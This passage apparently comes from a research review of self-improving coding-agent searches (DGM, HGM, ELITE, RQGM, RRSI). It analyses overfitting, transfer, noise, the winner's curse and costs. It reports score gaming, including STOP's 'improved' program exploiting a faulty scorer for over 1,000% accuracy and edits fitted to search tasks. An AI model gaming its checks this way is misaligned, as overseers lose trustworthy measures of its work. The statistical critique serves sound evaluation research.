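The Red Queen Gödel Machine is an attempt to improve the test along with the agents. Its name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep evolving because their competitors do. Iacob and colleagues divide a run into epochs. Within an epoch, one AI evaluator stays frozen and grades all the agents' work. Meanwhile, the search develops rival evaluators and tests them on the anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the old evaluator if it has done better on the anchor. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because agents graded by different evaluators can't be meaningfully compared.

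On DeepSWE, the evolving evaluator is the code reviewer, and the benchmark's own tests still count. HGM-H and the RQGM had found similarly good coders at equal search cost, but HGM-H then found nothing better for the rest of its run, while the RQGM kept improving. Since both used GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark, HGM-H had stalled at a search ceiling, and the changing evaluator apparently helped the RQGM past it. The evidence is thin, however. All the evolved scaffolds' scores in the table above correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 28, and if that is the size of the test set, the RQGM's lead at low effort is two tasks.

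The RQGM's more ambitious use is on work that has no benchmark. It evolved an agent that writes scientific papers, and a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of its papers, compared with 21.8% for HGM-H's writer. One of the four reviewers came from the RQGM's own run, but the other three also accepted its papers more often. No human reviewers took part, so it is unclear whether the papers were better or just better suited to AI reviewers. On olympiad proofs, the RQGM's best prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7 and a human-designed pipeline averaged 4.07, each with a standard error of about 0.4. Without the RQGM's own grader on the panel, the human-designed pipeline was ahead by 0.05 points.

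A changing evaluator removes the fixed cap on the agents' scores but makes progress harder to measure. Iacob and colleagues point out that a writer's scores from different epochs are not comparable, so they had to add a fixed panel afterwards. Detecting compounding in such a run would also require a fixed test, which would have its own maximum score.

The anchor also brings back the bounded-gain argument. An evaluator's accuracy on a fixed set of examples cannot exceed 100%, so the gains from replacing evaluators must shrink too. Iacob and colleagues recognise that the anchor may limit how good the evaluators become, so in some experiments they also reward new evaluators for rejecting work that the previous one had accepted. This produced a paper reviewer that was about equally strict with human and AI authors, whereas HGM-H's reviewer had favoured AI-written papers. But the extra reward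 made it less accurate on the anchor than the more lenient reviewer.

A system could escape the limit altogether by changing its anchor, but then a rising score might only mean that the test had become easier. Something like this happened by accident in STOP. Zelikman and colleagues' scoring function did not check the shape of its input, and one "improved" program returned its predictions in a form that gave it an accuracy of over 1,000%.

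## Whether the gains carry over to other tasks and models

STOP's faulty scoring function gave a high score to a program that solved nothing. A subtler problem is that an agent can actually solve more of the search tasks without getting better at other work. Compounding depends on that other work, because editing the agent's own repository is not one of the search tasks.

### How a run fits its search tasks

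A run reuses a small set of tasks many times. When Ren and colleagues reran the DGM and the HGM, the agents in each run made about 800 attempts at the same 60 tasks, or more than 13 per task. The search used the results to choose which agents to modify next.

An edit can raise the agent's score on the search tasks through gains that carry over to similar tasks, gains specific to the search tasks, or both. A run measures only the total, so an edit that adds three task-specific points outranks one that adds two points that carry over. Task-specific gains can accumulate over many rounds. Repeating the same tasks would not reveal them, so separating the two kinds of gain requires testing the agent on new tasks.

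The DGM can also overfit to its search tasks through the changes it proposes, since each proposal comes from a task that an agent failed. o1 is instructed to keep its proposals general, but a proposed feature can still suit a particular project without naming it.

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *RRSI*, a study of automatic scaffold search, that a search can also make the scaffold increasingly complex. Extra steps and longer context may raise a score by using more computation, without giving the agent a better method. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) reports that earlier studies found that gains from such searches shrank markedly or vanished on new tasks.

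### The DGM's own transfer tests

Zhang and colleagues tested their best agents with other models and on the other benchmark. For comparison, the first and fifth rows below use the same conditions as the search.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Model in the test | First agent | Evolved agent | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
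| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | apparently o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.7 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | apparently Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0% | 24.5% | 4.5 |

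The most striking result is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 59.5%, a larger gain than the model used in the search achieved. But this test changed only the model. The tasks were apparently the same 200 used in the search, so a scaffold fitted to them would have kept its advantage. The gain is also large because the first agent's crude scaffold had limited Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 19.0%, below o3-mini's score.

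The SWE-bench agent's score on Polyglot is much better evidence against fitting. That agent evolved entirely on Python projects, yet it solved 65 of Polyglot's 225 exercises (28.9%), which span six languages. The first agent solved 32. The agent that evolved on Polyglot solved 69, but its search had used 50 of the 225 exercises. If it solved 19 of those 50, as it had during the search, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 28.6%. On exercises outside its search, it would then have done no better than the SWE-bench agent did on the full benchmark without any prior exposure to it.

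By the same arithmetic, the first agent scored 14.3% on those 175 tasks. The Polyglot agent gained 24 percentage points on its search tasks and about 14 on the rest. The difference may come partly from fitting to the search tasks and partly from a lucky score on them.

Gains carried over much less from Polyglot to SWE-bench than in the other direction. The agent that evolved on Polyglot solved about nine more SWE-bench tasks out of 200 than the first agent, while the agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 60 more. This is unsurprising, since a run on single-file exercises offers little reward for developing tools for navigating a large project.

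The Polyglot agent also improved other models' results only slightly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each solved about three more exercises with its scaffold, while o3-mini had solved 37 more. Zhang and colleagues count the Claude 3.7 Sonnet result as further evidence that the improvements generalise across models. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) already solved more exercises with the first agent's scaffold than o3-mini did with the evolved one. The evolved scaffold seems to have compensated for weaknesses in o3-mini that Claude did not share.

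Zhang and colleagues also let the DGM evolve on Polyglot's Python tasks alone. The resulting agent did slightly better on Python than the agent that had evolved on all six languages. It did worse than that agent on the other languages, but still clearly beat both the first agent and Aider on them, so most of what it learned was not specific to Python.

### The reruns on SWE-bench Pro

The November 2026 reruns look far less favourable to the DGM. After each search, Ren and colleagues tested the final agents, without letting them evolve further, on the 60 Pro tasks, 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 50 from Polyglot. The table shows gains over the starting agent in percentage points.

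| System | Model | Pro (search tasks) | Verified | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DGM | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +26.7 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| HGM | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +28.3 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| ELITE | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +25.6 | +9.3 | +5.3 |
| DGM | Qwen-3.7-Plus | +16.7 | +6.0 | 0.0 |
| HGM | Qwen-3.7-Plus | +15.0 | +6.0 | +8.0 |
| ELITE | Qwen-3.7-Plus | +12.3 | +8.7 | +11.3 |

With DeepSeek, the DGM and the HGM gained more than 25 points on the tasks that guided their search and almost nothing on other benchmarks. ELITE, which searches without task results, kept a good part of its gain on the other two benchmarks. The contrast is weaker with Qwen. The HGM gained eight points on Polyglot, and the DGM and the HGM each gained six on Verified, though each of these figures comes from a single run.

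The Pro column does not compare the three methods fairly, because the final test used the same 60 tasks as the search, which gave the DGM and the HGM an advantage over ELITE. The other two columns use so few tasks that each task is worth two points. The DGM's −0.7 on Verified means that one of its three runs solved one fewer task and the other two showed no change. Still, with DeepSeek, every ELITE run scored higher than every DGM and HGM run on both transfer benchmarks.

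Ren and colleagues were also comparing their own method with its rivals, which is a reason for some caution. But five of the eight researchers also worked on the HGM, so they had little motive to make that system look bad.

The scaffolds were also tested with models other than the ones they had evolved with. When Qwen used scaffolds that had evolved with DeepSeek, it scored higher with ELITE's than with DGM's or HGM's on all three benchmarks. When DeepSeek used scaffolds that had evolved with Qwen, ELITE's came first or second on each benchmark.

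### Fitting is only part of the explanation

Ren and colleagues raise the possibility that the DGM and the HGM fitted the Pro tasks. Their ablations, all with DeepSeek, suggest that another factor was also involved.

| Variant | Uses task results? | Runs | Pro | Verified | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ELITE with three proposals per generation | no | 3 | +22.8 | +3.3 | −2.7 |
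| One proposal, adopted directly | no | 1 | +21.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Language model ranks seven children | no | 1 | +25.0 | +8.0 | −18.0 |
| Best of seven children on 30 Pro tasks | yes | 1 | +31.7 | +6.0 | −2.0 |

The first three variants had no Pro results to fit, yet the first two gained more than 20 points on Pro and little or nothing on the other benchmarks, much like the DGM. The third lost 18 points on Polyglot. The variant that did select on Pro scores gained six points on Verified. A large gain on Pro that does not carry over is therefore weak evidence of fitting, because it also appeared in two variants that could not fit to task results.

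The starting agent may explain much of the difference between Pro and Polyglot. It has the crude editor, shows only the first 10,000 characters of a file, and stops any command after two minutes. These limits matter more on Pro's long tasks in large repositories than on a short exercise. Some of the evolved features are also useful mainly in large projects. In one Qwen run, ELITE added code that finds the tests a change could affect. On a task from the web browser qutebrowser, that code picked 2 of 176 test files. A Polyglot exercise doesn't have nearly that many test files to choose from.

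This would also help reconcile the reruns with the DGM's own results. In 2025, the first agent solved 20.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and 14.2% of Polyglot, so a repaired editor could help on almost any task. With DeepSeek, the starting agent already solved 64% of the tasks in both transfer sets. A newer model can work around a bad editor, for instance by changing single lines from the command line, so it has less to gain from a better one. The Qwen results fit this pattern, since Qwen started lower, at 48% and 50%, and its transfer gains were larger than DeepSeek's in five of the six comparisons.

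But the starting agent cannot be the whole explanation, because ELITE gained 9.3 points on Verified with DeepSeek, while the DGM and the HGM gained almost none. Either ELITE's method of combining several edits produces more general tools, or 50 tasks are too few to tell whether the difference is real.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* ("harness" is another word for scaffold), Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also found no transfer. They split the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing the best scaffold and 34 for the final test. In their search method, AHE, an agent repeatedly revises the scaffold after reading reports on earlier attempts. The average final-test score across three models was 63.2% both before and after the search.

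Wang, Zhu and colleagues see severe overfitting here, but their other experiments suggest a simpler explanation, that the search found very little improvement to carry over. When they searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, AHE raised the average single-attempt score only from 67.6% to 69.7%. The search also ran for only five rounds and started from a scaffold with a single command-line tool, which they say is already enough for most solvable tasks in this benchmark.

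Another experiment checked whether the benchmark was the problem by letting the agent rewrite its scaffold while it played ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover. With Claude Opus 4.8, the agent's average score rose from 43.3 with a fixed scaffold to 77.5 with a fully editable one, for the same number of moves. The agent wrote tools that the games called for, such as one that compares successive frames. But each scaffold served only the game it was written for, so the experiment shows that self-modification can help a lot when the scaffold matters, but not that the gains carry over to other games.

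### Searching for edits that carry over

Designers can try to keep a search from overfitting to its tasks. In machine learning, regularisation means adding constraints that discourage a model from learning the quirks of its training data. Xia and colleagues apply regularisation to scaffold search in a method called RRSI. The model stays frozen and the search can still edit any part of the scaffold, but RRSI restricts how the search proposes edits and which ones it keeps.

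One restriction limits how many separate edits a proposal may bundle. In round t of a run with T rounds, the limit is roughly

bₜ = b_min + (b_max − b_min) × ½(1 + cos(πt/T))

If the maximum is five edits and the minimum is one, a proposal could contain five at the start, three at the midpoint and one at the end. Late changes are then small enough to tell which edit helped. The model that writes the proposals also receives a record of earlier attempts, so that it does not keep retrying failed ideas.

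Before testing a proposal, a critic (another call to the same model) reads the code and rejects anything that encodes task names, answers or other details of the benchmark. The order matters, because an edit that never receives a score cannot win on an inflated one. A proposal that passes the critic must score no lower than the best result so far minus δ, where δ is the variation that Xia and colleagues measured by testing the unchanged scaffold repeatedly. If its gain ΔS exceeds δ, it must also satisfy

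ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS

where ΔC is the relative increase in tokens, and β₀ and β₁ are constants that set how much extra cost a gain can justify. Finally, the search marks parts of the scaffold for deletion if they have stopped producing gains.

Xia and colleagues evolved scaffolds on 120 legal tasks from the Harvey LAB benchmark, then tested the scaffolds on 40 unseen tasks from the same benchmark and on three other benchmarks of professional work.

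| Scaffold | Search tasks | Unseen tasks, same benchmark | Three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting scaffold | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Search without the restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The unrestricted search gained 3.4 points on its own tasks, 2.0 on unseen legal tasks and only 0.6 on the other benchmarks. RRSI gained the least on the search tasks and the most everywhere else. The two middle columns show why a held-out part of the same benchmark is too easy a test: the two searches barely differ on it, but they differ by 3.3 points on the other benchmarks.

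Among the four older methods that Xia and colleagues tested, the two with the highest search scores also scored highest on the new benchmarks, in the same order, so a high search score is not a bad sign in itself. Xia and colleagues write that the ranking of methods "inverts" on the new benchmarks, but that is true mainly of RRSI.

The effect is smaller on coding. With Claude Opus 4.8, RRSI gained 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench, the benchmark used in its search, but only 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the gains were 14.1 and 2.2 points. Xia and colleagues then gave the scaffold from the Gemini run to a much weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Its Terminal-Bench score rose by only 3.4 points, from 11.2% to 14.6%, or about three tasks.

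*HarnessCompass* (2026) provides independent evidence for screening edits. It evolved a scaffold on 50 tasks, using a gate that blocks task-specific edits, and tested it on 450 others. The published totals imply that the starting scaffold solved about 51.6% of the 450. HarnessCompass gained 12 points on the search tasks and about 9 on the unseen ones, while AHE, which lacks the gate, gained 9 points on the search tasks and about 3 on the unseen ones. The gate probably explains some of this gap, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

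Another approach is to make the search tasks more varied. The multi-task study draws each batch of training tasks from five benchmarks in different fields, so an edit has to work on all five at once.

### Flaws in the tests

The strength of a transfer test depends on both the benchmark used to develop the agent and the one it is transferred to. Because o1 had read the official tests, answers could have leaked from them into the agents' code, and Zhang and colleagues cite transfer as evidence that none did. This is good evidence for the SWE-bench agent, since a memorised Django fix would not double its score on Polyglot. It does not rule out a mixture of general improvements and some that suited the tasks used in the search. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a change made only to raise a score may introduce vulnerabilities or unintended behaviour even when it succeeds.

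Language models grade the legal tasks and two of the three other benchmarks in the RRSI table, so an agent might score higher by writing in a style those models rate highly. Xia and colleagues therefore ran a separate search on engineering design, where simulators do the grading. RRSI gained 4.9 points on the engineering tasks used in the search and 4.3 on a second engineering benchmark, so its gains do not depend on grading by language models.

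Most of these studies use SWE-bench Verified, which has its own problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks (16% of the benchmark), had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks.

Yet Claude Opus 5 solves 97.0% of the full set, so it must pass at least 67 of those 82 tasks. It may remember the original fixes or guess the details that the tests require, and in either case a better scaffold would contribute little. Faulty and memorised tasks both limit how much a scaffold can help, so a small gain on Verified could understate how much an agent has improved. This cannot fully explain the DGM's result in the DeepSeek reruns, however, because ELITE's agents solved four or five more tasks than the starting agent on the same 50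 tasks with the same model.

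## How much a few short, noisy runs can show

ELITE's lead of four or five tasks out of 50 could come from better tools or from luck. To tell which, we need to know how much scores vary when the method stays the same. Scores can vary because the sample of tasks happens to suit one agent, or because the model solves a task on one attempt and fails it on the next. A second run with identical settings will also produce different edits and a different final agent.

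### Noise within a single test

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the model's own randomness. They ran three models, each in two scaffolds and at two temperature settings, ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. At temperature zero a model should always pick the most likely word, but rounding and the way servers batch requests still cause differences, and some standard deviations at that setting exceeded 1.5 points. Zhang and colleagues ran all the DGM's models at temperature 1.0.

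A stable average can hide a lot of variation on individual tasks. One of the agents solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that in five attempts it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% all five times. On more than a third of the tasks, it would therefore succeed in some of the five attempts and fail in others.

This noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks becomes about 2.4 points on 200 tasks and 4.3 points on 60.

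For an agent that attempts each of n tasks once and solves a share p, the binomial standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a benchmark score covers both the choice of tasks and the model's randomness. At a score of 50%, it is 6.5 points on 60 tasks and 3.5 points on 200. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a score of 50% on 60 tasks is compatible with a true score anywhere from 37% to 63%.

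To compare two independent scores, we divide their difference by its standard error, √(SE₁² + SE₂²). If the agents are equally good, the result, z, is above 2 or below −2 about one time in twenty.

| Comparison | Scores | Tasks | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DGM on SWE-bench, first and best agent | 20.0% and 50.0% | 200 | 6.6 |
| Fixed improver and full DGM, SWE-bench | 39.0% and 50.0% | 200 | 2.2 |
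| The same scores, if based on fewer tasks | 39.0% and 50.0% | 60 | 1.2 |
| Fixed improver and full DGM, Polyglot | 28.0% and 38.0% | 50 | 1.1 |
| DGM and HGM, SWE-bench Verified | 53.3% and 56.7% | 60 | 0.4 |
| HGM on SWE-bench Verified, first and best agent | 53.2% and 61.4% | 500 | 2.6 |
| ELITE from mini-swe-agent, all three benchmarks pooled | 71.3% and 80.0% | 160 | 1.8 |

The DGM's rise from 20% to 50% is far too large to be explained by this kind of noise. Its 11-point lead over the fixed improver is less certain. Two equally capable agents would show a gap that large about 3% of the time if tested on 200 tasks, and about 22% of the time if tested on 60. The fixed improver's score of 39.0% probably comes from 200 tasks, since it equals 78 out of 200 but doesn't match any whole number out of 60.

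### Comparing agents task by task

These z values treat the two scores as if they came from separate samples of tasks. If both agents took the same tasks, a paired comparison is more precise, because a task that both solve or both fail tells us nothing about which is better. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, write the variance of a paired difference as

(q − Δ²) / n

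where Δ is the difference between the scores and q is the share of tasks on which the agents' results differ. For the 11-point gap, z depends on q as follows:

| Share of tasks with different results | z on 60 tasks | z on 200 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50%, as for independent results | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 30% | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 3.6 |

The percentages alone don't determine q. Anyone with the logs of both runs could count it in a few minutes.

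A task-by-task comparison also shows whether a lead comes from many tasks or from one. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks, and a single task contributed an advantage of 0.300.

### One run for each method

Even a z of 3.6 would show only that one final agent beats another. The claim that recursion helps is about what the two methods usually produce, but Zhang and colleagues report only one SWE-bench run of each. Testing those two agents on more tasks would measure their performance more precisely, but it wouldn't show how another pair of runs would turn out.

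If the final scores of repeated runs had a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference between two runs of the same method would have a standard deviation of 8√2, or about 11 points, and the DGM's 11-point lead would be unremarkable. If the standard deviation were 2 points, it would be nearly impossible to get that lead by chance. With a single run per method, we cannot tell which case applies. Many of the DGM's later successes depend on one ancestor, agent 24, which is a reason not to assume the smaller figure.

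### The best of many noisy scores

Papers on self-improving agents usually report the best agent in an archive, and the agent with the highest score is likely to have been lucky. Suppose an archive contains 40 agents that all truly solve 45% of tasks, and each takes a test of 60 tasks. The standard error is 6.4 points, and the best of 40 normal draws lies on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. The expected top score is therefore

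45 + 2.16 × 6.4 ≈ 59%

A reader would see a 59% agent in an archive where no agent is better than any other. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

The calculation assumes that each agent's luck is independent. In a real run, the agents take the same tasks, so an easy sample raises all their scores together. If the only luck that differs between agents is the model's randomness, which varies scores by about 4.3 points on 60 tasks, the expected top score is about 54%.

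The DGM's staged testing removes part of the effect. If the lucky agent from the first example then solves 45% of the 140 extra tasks, its score falls from 59% on the first 60 tasks to about 49% on all 200. That is still four points too high, because the 60 tasks on which it was lucky still count toward the score.

However, selecting the highest score cannot explain the DGM's whole gain. If 40 agents each had a true solve rate of 20%, the best would score about 31% on 60 tasks by chance, which is below the threshold for the 200-task test.

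How much of a winner's lead is real depends on how much the agents truly differ. In the simplest version of Hu and Tang's model, the real share of the winner's lead over the average agent is

s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of true skill and e is that of the noise. If true skill varies by 5 points, about 38% of the lead is real after a test on 60 tasks, and 67% after a test on 200. If it varies by 10 points, the shares are 71% and 89%.

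Hu and Tang also measured the effect in working loops. Small Qwen models repeatedly rewrote the instruction they used for a task, and the loop kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of selection items. The researchers scored the results separately on 600 items that the loop never saw. After 11 to 20 generations, the selection score had become inflated by the following amounts, beyond any gap for the starting instruction:

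| Selection items | Average inflation |
| --- | --- |
| 16 | 13.6 points |
| 64 | 7.2 points |
| 256 | 1.7 points |

The test in the middle row is close in size to the 60 tasks that many coding-agent searches use. These loops rewrote a single instruction and kept no archive, so the exact figure may not carry over to coding-agent searches. But they too reuse a small test and favor high scores, which causes the inflation.

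The more candidates a search tries, the more luck inflates its best score. In simulations from *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), reporting the best score inflated results by 1.5 points with three candidates and by 4.0 points with 50. When two equally good systems tried different numbers of candidates, the one that tried more scored higher 71% to 88% of the time.

The HGM tries to avoid choosing a final agent that was only lucky. Wang and colleagues noticed that many agents solved their first ten tasks, but their success rates then fell quickly, because easy tasks finish sooner and their results arrive first. The HGM therefore ranks each agent by a success rate near the bottom of its plausible range, which places an agent with 34 successes in 60 attempts above one with 7 in 10. This helps the search pick a good agent, but that agent's score on those tasks may still be too high.

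### Testing the winner again

The remedy is to choose the winner on one set of tasks and score it on another. Because the second set wasn't used to choose the winner, luck on it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. In simulations from *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, a method that scored on separate data kept the bias within 0.4 points.

The starting agent has to take the new test too, because the new tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a study outside coding, searched for reward signals for learning agents and then rescored the finalists under new random conditions. All three finalists from an evolutionary method scored lower, as the winner's curse predicts, but all three from random search scored higher, perhaps partly because the conditions had changed.

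Both the DGM and the HGM papers tested their winners and starting agents on tasks that were at least partly new.

| Search | Gain on search tasks | Test of the winner | First agent | Best agent | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DGM on Polyglot | 24.0 points | full Polyglot, 225 tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% | 4.3 |
| DGM on SWE-bench | 30.0 points | full Polyglot, 225 tasks | 14.2% | 28.9% | 3.8 |
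| HGM on SWE-bench Verified | 8.2 points | 207 unseen SWE-bench Lite tasks | 34.8% | 40.1% | 1.1 |

On Polyglot, the agent the DGM selected for its high score solved 38.0% of the tasks used in the search but 30.7% of the full benchmark. The starting agent, which was not selected for its score, scored almost the same on both. The selected agent still clearly outperformed the starting agent on the full benchmark.

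The HGM's gain on unseen tasks is 11 tasks out of 207, which is too small to rule out chance without a paired comparison.

Ren and colleagues reran the DGM's and HGM's final agents on the same 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks as before. This removes the advantage of earlier lucky attempts, but not the advantage of a scaffold fitted to those tasks.

Testing on a small set of new items removes the bias, but the estimate remains imprecise. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 new items, the estimated gains were correct on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

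### The runs that researchers repeated

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM three times on Polyglot and report a mean score of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. On 50 tasks, these figures are possible only if the runs solved 19, 21 and 21 tasks. The paper's main result, 38.0%, therefore appears to come from the worst of the three runs.

Three runs give a wide interval for the mean, because they also have to supply the estimate of the spread. The multiplier is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96:

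40.7 ± 4.30 × 2.3 / √3, or about 35% to 46%

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the DGM's results are consistent and reproducible. That is a fair description of the top score on these 50 tasks. Similar top scores are weaker evidence that the final agents were equally good, because the highest of many noisy scores varies less from run to run than a single score does.

The three DGM runs also provide a rough comparison for the fixed improver. A fourth run from the same distribution would have a 95% chance of scoring between about 29% and 52%. The fixed improver scored 28.0%, just below that range, and the greedy version scored 30.0%, just inside it. This is some evidence that recursion helped on Polyglot, but it depends on one control run that missed the range by a single task.

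Ren and colleagues treat a complete run as the unit of replication and ran each method three times with DeepSeek.

| Method | Pro scores in three runs | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DGM | 86.7%, 85.0%, 88.3% | 86.7% | 1.7 |
| HGM | 86.7%, 88.3%, 90.0% | 88.3% | 1.7 |

The HGM leads by 1.7 points, but the 95% interval runs from about −2 to +5, so these runs do not show which method is better. Wang and colleagues' earlier comparison put the HGM ahead of the DGM by two tasks out of 60, but it reported no error bars and is no stronger as evidence.

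The evidence for ELITE's lead over the DGM on SWE-bench Verified is stronger. The lead averages 10.0 points over three runs of each system, with an interval from 7 to 13. But this interval accounts only for differences between runs on the same 50 tasks. For one pair of agents whose outcomes differ on 30% of the tasks, the standard error of the lead on a new sample of 50 would be about 7.6 points. ELITE very probably does better on these 50 tasks, but its advantage on the whole benchmark could be much smaller or larger.

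### Why the shape of the curve is uncertain

Forecasters care more about where the curve is heading than about the final score. The table shows three curves that all start at 20% and reach 50% after 80 iterations. The logistic curve is S-shaped and levels off at 55%.

| Iteration | Linear | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 55% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 20 | 27.5% | 25.1% | 29.6% |
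| 40 | 35.0% | 31.6% | 38.8% |
| 60 | 42.5% | 39.8% | 45.7% |
| 80 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 160 | 80.0% | over 100% | 54.7% |

Halfway through the run, the linear and exponential curves are 3.4 points apart, which is about one standard error on 200 tasks and half of one on 60. The exponential and logistic curves are 7.2 points apart, which is only about one standard error on 60 tasks. But if the run continued to iteration 160, the logistic curve would have almost levelled off, the linear curve would have reached 80%, and the exponential curve would have passed the highest possible score.

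Extra iterations add less information than they appear to on the chart, because the best score so far changes only when an agent sets a record. A curve drawn over 80 iterations may contain only four or five informative points. A logistic curve has three adjustable parameters, so it can closely fit almost any rising sequence that short.

Some of the record scores may also be due to luck. SICA's best score so far rose to 47% at iteration 9 and 53% at iteration 14, but its seven scores from iteration 9 onwards average 44.6%. Seven equally good agents with that average would be expected to have a best score of 51% to 54% on 50 tasks, depending on how correlated the random variation in their scores is. SICA may have kept improving after iteration 9, but the 53% score is not evidence that it did.

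Taking agents from evenly spaced points in a run and rescoring them on fresh tasks would give a better curve. Ren and colleagues did part of this when they tested ELITE's intermediate agents after the search, but only for one run and on the same 60 tasks.

### What an adequate test would require

Consider a test of whether the full DGM produces better final agents than a fixed improver. Let δ be the smallest difference worth detecting and σ the standard deviation of final scores across repeated runs. For an 80% chance of detecting δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs needed for each method is roughly

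n = 15.7 × σ² / δ² + 1, rounded up

| Standard deviation across runs | To detect 11 points | To detect 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 points | 3 runs per method | 7 runs per method |
| 5 points | 5 runs per method | 17 runs per method |
| 8 points | 10 runs per method | 42 runs per method |

Nobody knows which row applies to SWE-bench. The Polyglot runs suggest the top row, but a standard deviation estimated from three runs is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 14 points. A sensible study would start with a few pilot runs to estimate the standard deviation.

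Researchers should test each final agent on many tasks that the search never used. Suppose the agents' true skill varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. On a 500-task test, the model's randomness adds a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which brings the combined figure to 3.4, and detecting a 5-point difference takes nine runs per method. On a 60-task test, it adds 4.3 points, which brings the combined figure to 5.3, and the same comparison takes 19 runs. Extra test tasks are much cheaper than extra runs. A search that used 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified would leave 300 for the final test.

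Researchers should test all the final agents on the same held-out tasks and compare the results task by task. They should also give the two methods equal budgets. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that scaffold search did no better on Terminal-Bench than simple ways of using a similar budget to solve the tasks. They would have missed this if they had compared scaffold search only with the starting agent.

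The researchers should fix the plan before the first run. It should specify the main comparison, the number of runs, the held-out tasks and how to choose each run's final agent using only results from the search. It should also state how to handle a run that crashes, as SICA's did in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Otherwise, the researchers can make these choices after seeing which ones favour their method.

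In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, performance sometimes degraded when the loop found no real improvements, as another group had also reported. They then registered a plan and ran a larger study, in which the degradation did not reappear. The larger study confirmed that using more selection items reduces inflation. But more items raised the real gain on only one of the two tasks reported, and the stricter acceptance rules they tested did no better than keeping whatever scored higher.

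Testing for compounding takes even more runs. The test compares improvers from the start, middle and end of each run, using swap tests, to see whether the second half added more than the first. If the three measurements are equally noisy and independent, this contrast has three times the variance of a simple comparison between the first and last improver. If 17 runs could detect a given difference between two improvers, detecting a difference of the same size between the two halves' gains would therefore take about 50. The coding-agent searches described above ran any one configuration at most five times.

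## What a benchmark point costs

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a single DGM run on SWE-bench costs about $22,000 and takes about two weeks, so fifty runs of DGM alone would cost about $1.1 million. Cost also matters because compounding can mean that later gains cost less, which benchmark scores alone don't show.

### Where the money goes

Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) costs about $350, or $5.83 per task. That price and the number of child agents at each stage of testing are enough to reconstruct most of the total cost.

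| Item | Quantity | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 10 tasks | 80 children | $4,670 |
| Next 50 tasks | 41 working children | $11,960 |
| Writing the modifications, if each costs as much as one task | 80 | $470 |
| Remainder, for the 140-task tests and o1's proposals | – | $4,900 |

The first two rows make up three-quarters of the total. A 140-task test costs about $820, so the remaining quarter would pay for about six such tests. Even if a modification cost five times as much as a benchmark task, all 80 modifications would cost $2,300, about a tenth of the bill.

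This reconstruction is rough. The same method gives at least $12,250 for the run with a fixed improver, whose cost Zhang and colleagues put at about $10,000. Broken agents probably fail early and cost little. Even if they cost nothing, testing the working children on their first 60 tasks would account for 65% of the full run's cost.

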